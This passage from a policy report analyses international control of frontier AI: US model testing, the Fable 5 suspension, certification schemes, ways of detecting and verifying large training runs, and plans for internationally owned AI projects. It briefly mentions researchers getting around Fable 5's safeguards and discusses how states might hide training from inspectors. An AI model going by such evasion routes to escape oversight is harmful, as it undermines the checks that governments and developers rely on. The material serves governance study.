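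A measure of ability avoids the main weakness of the European threshold, since a small model that is good at hacking will still score highly. Keeping the benchmark secret also stops developers from training their models to score just below the line, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike. The government will also help choose which partners get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it in September.

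The US government has staff who can test AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

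Lilienthal's board worried about recruiting good scientists. The US government did recruit an expert to run CAISI, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares for the job. Burns lost it after four days because White House officials worried about those ties to Anthropic. An international inspectorate would also have difficulty finding industry experts whom governments trust, and it would have to satisfy several governments instead of one.

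### The order against Fable 5

Ten days after the order ruled out compulsory approval, the government forced a commercial model offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of organisations that defend software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

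The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a better filter and worked with officials for two weeks. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The American government acted within three days of the model's release. It could do so without owning anything, because the company, its staff and its legal existence were all subject to American law. No international body has ever acted this fast against a technology in use. The IAEA took about six years to find Iran in non-compliance over unexplained traces of uranium.

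However, stopping a service is easier than stopping a training run. The directive concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic kept the weights and remained free to train the next model. The government also had no such power over foreign developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. If so, the shutdown removed very little dangerous ability from the world.

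The episode reflects badly on the government's competence, though most of the evidence comes from the company it acted against. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department shut down a model whose safeguards another part rated highly. But the public may not know the real reason for the shutdown. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this with it. If officials did have such intelligence, a quick and overbroad order was easier to defend.

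Accountability is the more serious weakness. The department did not publish the letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the legal basis was also unsettled, because export law covers things that cross a border or pass to a foreigner. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, and customers received only its answers. Nobody had clearly established whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which sounds much like the licensing that the order of 2 June had ruled out.

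Other disputes also made it hard to know what the government wanted. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that step "Orwellian". National supervision does have the advantage that a company can take its government to court, as this dispute shows. In June, though, Anthropic had its main product switched off, and it obeyed first and negotiated afterwards, as most companies would in that position.

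The directive also deliberately treated foreigners worse than Americans. A hospital in Spain that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, and neither the hospital nor the Spanish government had any say. National regulation gives other countries no vote, even when they depend on the product. This is a better argument for some kind of international control than any argument about regulators' technical skill. Iran had a similar complaint about Eurodif, but Eurodif's shareholders at least had a contract.

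### Whether fear of rivals has weakened the rules

Each government worries that strict rules will slow its own companies while its rivals carry on. An example with invented numbers shows how this worry can stop both sides from acting. Suppose a country gains 6 from the accidents a strict rule prevents. If only one country is strict, it also loses 10 because its companies fall behind, and its rival gains 10. If both are strict, each gains 6. A country does better by staying lax whatever its rival does, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival is strict, and 0 instead of −4 if the rival is lax. So both stay lax and get 0, although each would get 6 if both were strict.

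In the clearest real case, competition with China delayed an American order on AI safety and probably helped to weaken it. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the White House planned to sign the order in May 2026, then cancelled the signing because Trump worried that it would harm the American lead over China. The cancelled draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order gave it 30. A domestic dispute between officials who feared cyberattacks and officials who disliked regulation also shaped the result.

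The EU's 2026 decision to postpone some of its AI rules is weaker evidence than it looks that fear of America and China drives European policy. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, by sixteen months to December 2027. Those rules are not mainly about frontier models. The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states objected to the pace, and that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The powers over frontier models took effect on the planned date, though they would have been the obvious rules to delay if that fear had been driving policy.

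The argument also doesn't explain why the US government became stricter in 2026. In the invented example, a country that values the rule at 12 instead of 6 will adopt it even if its rival does not, because it still gains 2 overall. Mythos seems to have led some officials to value regulation more in this way. A model that can break into American banks endangers Americans whatever China does, so the US government has reason to test it even without a treaty.

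Strict rules can even hurt rivals. The Decoder suggests that the mandatory testing OpenAI asked for would favour large, rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Rules about who may sell in a country also apply to foreign companies, so they reduce its own companies' lead less than rules about who may train there. This may be one reason governments have regulated release more than training. Fear of falling behind has probably kept them from making rules that would slow training, though it has not stopped them from making other rules.

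### Certifying countries instead of companies

Governments that weaken their rules because they fear one another could try to adopt the same rules together. In 2023 Trager and several colleagues proposed a way to do this without shared ownership, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would set minimum standards and certify each country whose regulation met them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the same idea to chips alone.

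Trager's article of December 2026 proposes a version that governments could set up in months. Its main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The task force began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration by seven rich countries, not with a treaty. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, but does not inspect banks itself, and it lists the countries that fail. Banks then avoid customers in the listed countries, because a mistake could lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

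The body for AI would work in a similar way. Its standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. It would get information from developers and from the companies that supply computing power. Members could refuse to trade with countries that did not meet the standards. For instance, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

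Checking compliance would be harder than Trager thinks, because the international body would have to do more than read a country's laws. In September 2026, the American rules consisted of a voluntary framework that the White House had not published, a classified benchmark and an export directive in a private letter. The rules that matter most for frontier models are the ones governments are most tempted to keep secret. The EU has a detailed public law but few people to enforce it. The money laundering task force learned to judge whether laws work in practice as well as whether they exist.

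The threat to cut off trade is also least convincing against the countries that matter most. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it then. The task force's penalties depend heavily on the dollar, and so on the United States. In AI, the United States would be one of the two main countries being judged. It designs most of the leading chips, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands cutting it off because American testing was only voluntary. China already faces American limits on advanced chips, so it has less to lose, although the prospect of regaining access to them might attract it.

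Trager believes that China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. That seems possible, since they would keep their companies, their secrets and their own regulators, and no foreign inspector would visit a data centre. The plan is much more likely to win governments' consent than anything Baruch proposed, but it would detect little beyond what companies and governments choose to disclose. A government that secretly supported a forbidden project would also be the one reporting on it.

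### What an "IAEA for AI" would need

Many people who find this too weak call for an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's leaders made the comparison in 2023 when they suggested an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies use the most powerful models. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants, since each country decides whether its own reactors are safe enough to run. An agency that could hold back a model would therefore be much stronger than the IAEA, and closer to the international licensing that Lilienthal's board wanted for research reactors.

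Belfield's version is closer to the original because the agency would monitor each country's own regulation. It relies on national regulators as much as Trager's plan does, but it adds an outside monitor that checks more than the written laws.

The IAEA's inspection methods would need to change for AI training. Occasional visits can work for uranium, which stays in place unless someone moves it, but a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a month. An inspector who came once a year could miss eleven training runs of that size, so an AI agency would need some kind of continuous monitoring, which may or may not be technically possible. It would have far fewer sites to watch than the IAEA's 1,400, at least as long as frontier training needs so many chips.

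Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Trager compared the main forms of control in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They considered national standards promising for AI in general but less reliable where countries are racing one another. For militarily important technologies, they found only one multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent, which they call "NPT+". Under this arrangement, countries that have the technology limit its spread and agree on norms for using it.

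National regulation has more history behind it than internationalisation because it requires less of the leading countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, so they could support the treaty while giving up little. Agreements with inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, require more, but each country still runs its own factories. International ownership requires the leading country to give up its lead first. However, an AI treaty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms would mostly protect the positions of the United States and China and leave them free to race each other, the danger that most worries many supporters of international control.

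The precedents are also fewer than they seem. Great powers have seriously discussed handing a military technology to an international owner only once, and those talks would probably have failed on any terms. Their failure is much better evidence that internationalisation is untried than that governments would always reject it.

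## Whether large AI training runs can be detected and checked

Any agreement to limit AI training would need a way to find undeclared runs, whether an international body owned the permitted data centres or only inspected them. Lilienthal's board thought this was manageable for atomic weapons because good uranium was scarce and a secret bomb programme would be enormous. Many people now hope that chips can fill the role for AI that uranium did for atomic weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison often object that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect. That is true of software, but training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city.

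### How chips compare with uranium

| What the 1946 plan relied on | Uranium | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The key input is scarce and comes from few places | False by the 1950s | True of new chips |
| Unauthorised possession is a clear danger signal | True under an exclusive right | False, since most AI chips do ordinary work |
| Safe uses can be kept apart from dangerous ones | Partly, through low enrichment | Partly, and less reliably |
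| A secret effort is too large to hide | False once centrifuges became small | Mostly true of the largest runs, but less so each year |
| Rivalry gives states a motive to cheat | True | True |
| A supervisor must do the work to understand it | Doubtful, since IAEA inspectors train at a national laboratory | Doubtful, though it would need its own research on monitoring |
| Inspection by foreigners causes friction | Less than the board feared, because states agreed to little of it | Probably true, since data centres hold valuable secrets |

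AI chips compare best with uranium on scarcity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Prospectors kept finding uranium in new places, whereas a new source of chips has to be built. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider it infeasible today to build a secret factory for frontier chips.

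China is the main exception to this concentration, because Huawei has its own supply chain. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. An agreement that included China would also need inspectors in the factories in that supply chain.

A supervisor who began counting new chips today would also miss all the chips already sold. This problem shrinks fairly quickly while the industry is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, today's chips would make up 38 per cent of total capacity after one year and 15 per cent after two. But they would still work, and if a treaty froze production, they would remain most of the world's supply.

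An inspector can learn much less from finding AI chips than from finding a uranium mine. The leading AI laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google and Meta, for instance, use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. A photograph of a hall full of chips is therefore not evidence of forbidden training.

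The board hoped that denatured fuel would let nations run reactors without getting material for bombs. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar restriction for chips, limiting the speed of the links between them. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but a small group can run a finished model by itself. If chips could communicate quickly only within small groups, they would be good at running models and bad at training them. As with denaturing, this would work only as long as nobody could undo it, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

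Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into producing those attempts, which means running the model in the ordinary way. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on both training and running. Regulators would then not have to tell the two apart, but the caps would restrict far more lawful business than a cap on training alone.

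Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather ban dangerous development directly than count operations. But they think people understand the dangers too poorly for that, so they propose checking that nobody is using chips for large training runs. They would exclude from these checks as many computers as possible that could not support such a run, starting with personal computers.

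### How many missing chips would matter

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1×10²¹ in 90 days. Completing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time therefore takes about 32,000 chips. If the world has 10 million such chips and 1 per cent of them are unaccounted for, the missing 100,000 are enough for three such runs.

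Those round numbers are now too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million around the end of 2025. Another year of growth at 2.6 times brings that to about 50 million. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. A run of that size needs about 161,000 chips for 90 days. One per cent of the world's stock is now 500,000 chips, still enough for three runs, because the stock and the size of the run have both grown fivefold.

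The answer could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who trained in 8-bit would need about half as many chips. On the other hand, the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and companies no longer publish most of their totals. A run one year further along that trend would take 2.5×10²⁷ operations and need about 800,000 chips, more than the missing 1 per cent.

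Better algorithms change the result much more over time. Under the table's assumptions, developers need a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same ability, and the number of missing chips stays at 500,000.

| Years from now | Operations needed to match the 5×10²⁶ run | Chips needed for 90 days | Runs the missing chips could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | 161,000 | 3 |
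| 1 | 1.7×10²⁶ | 54,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.6×10²⁵ | 18,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.9×10²⁵ | 6,000 | 84 |

How small a training run the supervisor must be able to detect depends on what the agreement is for. If it is meant to keep a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of everyone's reach, the supervisor has to look for smaller and smaller runs as algorithms improve. If it only has to stop a secret project from overtaking the declared ones, the job is easier, because the declared projects also benefit from better algorithms and have more chips. An agreement that halted frontier training might also slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale, but nobody knows by how much.

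Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would limit a single training run to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. For a 90-day run, the lowest limit corresponds to about 320 chips and the highest to about 320,000. Inspectors might well be able to enforce the highest limit but not the lowest.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Supply accounts, satellite images and ordinary inspections would support these layers. The methods are at very different stages of development.

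| Evidence | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and supply accounts | Who received each chip | Companies have the records, but there is no international register |
| Satellite images and power records | Where the large data centres are | Outside researchers already use them |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Ready for counting chips, but not for judging what they compute |
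| Records of computing, repeated on trusted machines | Whether declared work took place as described | Research problems remain |
| Secure hardware | What a chip did, with the least room for error | Basic versions are common, but none has proved itself against a determined state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any violation | Ready, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |

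### Keeping track of chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because a chip is either in its rack or missing. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each transfer and auditing a random sample. If 1 per cent of registered chips have disappeared and an auditor asks to see 300 chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. A sample of 300 is enough whether the register lists 1 million chips or 50 million.

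This works only if the chips are on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, or about 5 per cent, untraced. That is a larger share than in the worked example, although many of these chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide. The public estimates are also too rough to reveal a gap of 1 per cent. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end, and Federal Reserve (2026) figures for Chinese computing are lower bounds because so much of it is opaque.

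Chip smuggling is the best available test of how well governments keep track of chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many arrived anyway, using two methods. One adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The other starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, and gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

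The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at that time and roughly a third of China's. That would be enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's if a single developer had all the chips. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is noticed. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Fairly simple accounting has nevertheless produced several of the leads on restricted chips reaching China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Trade statistics contain a similar gap, with China recording 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only 0.6 billion of exports to China.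 C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

A chip register could still work. China never agreed to the American controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Under a treaty, China itself would have to declare them. But it would first have to admit to owning several hundred thousand chips that the controls were meant to keep out, and an amnesty for old purchases might be the only way to get them onto the register.

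### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres are easy to detect because they need a strong power supply and cooling equipment that few buildings of their size have. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the test that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. The smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings, and their electricity use doesn't stand out. The study is too small to establish the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

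If the limit is roughly 10,000 chips, a run that now needs 161,000 would drop below it in about two and a half years under the worked example's assumptions. New chips also do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so the building's power use would fall even faster than the chip count suggests.

Outside researchers have quickly become better at finding the big sites. An early version of Epoch AI's survey covered 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by November it included 99 sites. However, the researchers learn of many sites from company announcements, news reports and building permits, so they have mostly found sites whose owners were not hiding them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with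 Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such documents and as one of several methods for future agreements.

Sites in China are harder to study, but not impossible. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre. That is the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, which could repeat Grok 4's training in four or five months. Outside estimates of a site's size don't show what it is computing.

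Concealment makes detection and checking less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what it is doing, and occasional visits reveal less at bigger sites, which can finish a training run between visits. The largest site Epoch AI lists is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Under the assumptions used above, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in two days and repeat Grok 4's training in ten days. Unlike North Korea's plutonium, a chip also keeps no lasting trace of how it was used.

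Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a training run after it has finished. The operator keeps a sealed record of each run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the run probably took place as the operator said.

Repeating a declared job can't show that there were no other jobs, so inspectors would also have to estimate the total number of operations the chips performed, using power use and other measurements, and subtract the operations in the declared jobs. Anything left over would need an explanation. The IAEA balances its accounts of uranium in much the same way, and both methods are weak at large sites, where a small percentage error can hide a large amount. Colossus 2 could perform about 1.9×10²⁸ operations in a year. Even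 if inspectors could measure its work to within 1 per cent, they could not rule out 1.9×10²⁶ undeclared operations, almost twice the number that triggers California's rules.

Other methods would reduce this error by monitoring the chips' work more directly. Devices attached to the network could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. These devices might work in existing data centres, although the strongest versions would require new hardware. The chips themselves could also keep secure logs of what they run. These logs could leave the least room for error, but a government would have to trust chips designed by a rival's companies. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around both the devices and the logs until engineers have made substantial progress and others have tried hard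 to break them.

Secure hardware could be useful before any treaty exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that developers could use it to prove how much computing and data went into a model, or that the model had passed a safety test. If every publicly available model matched a verified training run, outsiders would have some reason to believe there were no large secret runs. That reasoning fails for models their owners never release. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that the hardware can reveal nothing about data centres that don't have it.

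If other checks don't give enough confidence, the supervisor can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort for known sites. It would be extremely expensive, and it may interrupt services to hospitals and banks when only a few racks in a data centre are under suspicion. Better monitoring is valuable mainly because it would let lawful work continue.

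Monitoring could also cause the friction that Lilienthal's board expected from foreign inspectors. A device that reads the traffic between chips might expose a company's code or a government's secrets, and one that can stop the chips gives whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data with methods that don't disclose it and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Devices that both sides could examine beforehand might be less objectionable than hundreds of inspectors asking questions, but no two rival governments have yet agreed to try them.

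### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a secret training run. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20.

People don't act independently, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest, and may be able to punish potential informants' families. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how well these methods work. The methods would probably work best in open countries, where other evidence may also be easiest to find. If AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project would also need fewer people.

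### Training across several sites

Satellite evidence works best when a large training run takes place in one building. Frontier developers have generally preferred this because sending data between distant sites slows training. Some newer methods let sites exchange results less often, which makes it easier to spread a run across several of them. As these methods improve, it will be harder to infer the size of a run from the size of any one building.

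Spreading a training run across several sites takes at least as many chips as running it at one, and usually somewhat more. A register that recorded who owns each chip would still reveal an unusual accumulation, even if no single site stood out. More sites also need more staff, suppliers and network connections, so more people might reveal the work. The main effect of spreading it out is that the supervisor has to rely more on chip records than on images of buildings.

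A more serious difficulty would arise if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, because a supervisor would then have to watch millions of owners instead of a few dozen companies. Most of the proposals cover only specialised AI chips, to avoid having inspectors count gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether ordinary computers could be used for a violation.

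None of these methods would work if a model's weights were released, because people could download the model instead of training it. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear technology has no real equivalent, because someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

### What an owner could find that a regulator could not

If one organisation had the exclusive right to train models above some limit, anyone else's run above that limit would clearly be a violation, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Such runs are now legal almost everywhere, so a government that discovered one in another country would have no grounds to complain.

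An exclusive right to train large AI models would not make other people's data centres suspicious, because other people could still use large numbers of chips to run models. For possession alone to be a danger signal, as in the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the international body would need the exclusive right to possess large clusters of chips. It would have to take over most of an industry with computing power equal to about 50 million H100 chips, 71 per cent of which five American companies own.

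A licensing rule could produce a similar signal without transferring ownership. It would require owners to register every cluster above a certain size and open it to inspectors, and an unregistered cluster would be a violation however it was used. Suppose satellites can see 1,000 large data centres, two of which are secret training sites. Without a register, a government that picked one at random would find a secret site 0.2 per cent of the time. If the register lists 990 of the lawful sites and misses eight through clerical error, the government has only ten unregistered sites to investigate, including the two secret ones.

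International operation has a considerable advantage at declared sites, because the staff who schedule jobs on a cluster know what it is supposed to be doing and don't have to infer it from electricity use. While monitoring technology is immature, international operation may be the best way to stop a permitted data centre from doing forbidden work, although somebody would still have to check the operator. It would be most valuable at places like Colossus 2, where a small error in accounting for the site's computing could conceal an entire training run.

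International ownership does not help to find a secret facility. An international owner would have the same satellite images as a regulator and would need the same records of chips, rights of access and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. They also expect the search for hidden chips to be the first to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

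## Plans for an internationally owned AI project, and what states would give up

An international staff would know what its own data centres were computing, and several authors have described how such a staff might take over frontier training. The most sweeping plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would make one research centre the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought in January 2026 and named after the satellite organisation, would give the United States a majority of the votes. Belfield suggested a partnership between the United States, its allies and their AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and encourage investors worldwide to buy their shares. Others have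 called for a "CERN for AI", a phrase with several meanings.

| Plan | What members would own | Who would join | How they would vote | Training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One research centre and its models | Any state that signs the treaty | No rule proposed | Illegal above a compute limit |
| CERN for AI | Shared data centres, sometimes models too | European, Western or all states | Varies | Usually legal |
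| Intelsat for AGI | Shares in the project, which owns the models | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States | Needs the project's approval above 10²⁷ operations |
| Allied partnership | Data centres built with companies | The United States and its allies | The United States decides after consulting | Legal, but the partnership gets the best chips first |
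| Open global investment | Shares in AI companies | Anyone who can buy them | By class of share | Legal, unless the host licenses only one company |

MAGIC would hold an exclusive right to carry out the largest training runs, as would MacAskill's project. A CERN for AI would normally be one more developer competing with the others. Belfield's partnership would start as an additional developer and might eventually become a near-monopoly.

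### MAGIC and the several CERNs

MAGIC's founders would limit everyone else's training runs to about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. The centre would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for designs whose behaviour it could predict, and stop if it could not show that they were safe. Any state could join and share in the results, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

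Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a low compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues describe what a monopoly should do in much more detail than who should control it. They leave out how members would vote, and they explicitly set political feasibility aside.

"CERN for AI" can mean a shared centre for AI research in general, for socially useful AI, for safety research or for training frontier models. Belfield finds the comparison misleading for frontier training, because particle physics has little military use, so rivals can share it. He thinks the American F-35 fighter programme is a better model. Allies joined it in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

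In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending 100 billion euros over five to seven years on AI research inspired by CERN. Private commitments to the European Future AI Initiative come to less than 1 per cent of that sum.

### The American majority in MacAskill's plan

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make it easier for China to join later.

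The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obey the project's limits, and other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

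The United States could reach the two-thirds vote threshold alone if companies bought the whole 23 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would make up 67.5 per cent of those. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits. The omission is probably an oversight in a document he calls work in progress, but the smaller founders would want to correct it before signing.

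The ban on training outside the project is also less strict in the draft treaty than in MacAskill's summary. Members could still train above 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and could verify that the new model would not meaningfully automate AI research. This is closer to international licensing than to a strict monopoly. The limit is twice the size of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, so at first it would restrict only runs larger than any known so far.

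MacAskill's treaty would be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members won a larger say when they replaced their temporary agreement with a permanent one. But the partners in an AI project have influence because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Korean memory, and it might depend on them much less once it had AGI.

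### Belfield's ranking

Belfield's partnership would build one large data centre as a trial, then a bigger one if the trial succeeded. Companies would eventually move their largest training runs into it. No law would require this, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and supply everyone else a generation later. Belfield's inspectorate and chip agreement would do some of the supervising.

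Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
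| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one author's judgement and don't show how large the differences are. Feasibility also differs from the other properties, because a project has to exist before it can be safe or peaceful. The top rank for resisting misuse is doubtful too, because Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and host the data centres, while its allies could complain or leave. An ally that left would withdraw its money and perhaps its chip-making machines, but the trained models would stay in the United States.

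### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Open global investment requires the least from governments. Bostrom describes it as an improved version of the current system, in which AI companies sell shares worldwide and the host government regulates them and promises not to seize them. Private investors would pay for it, and it could start at once because company law already exists.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today. The difference is small, and most people in poor countries would own almost nothing either way.

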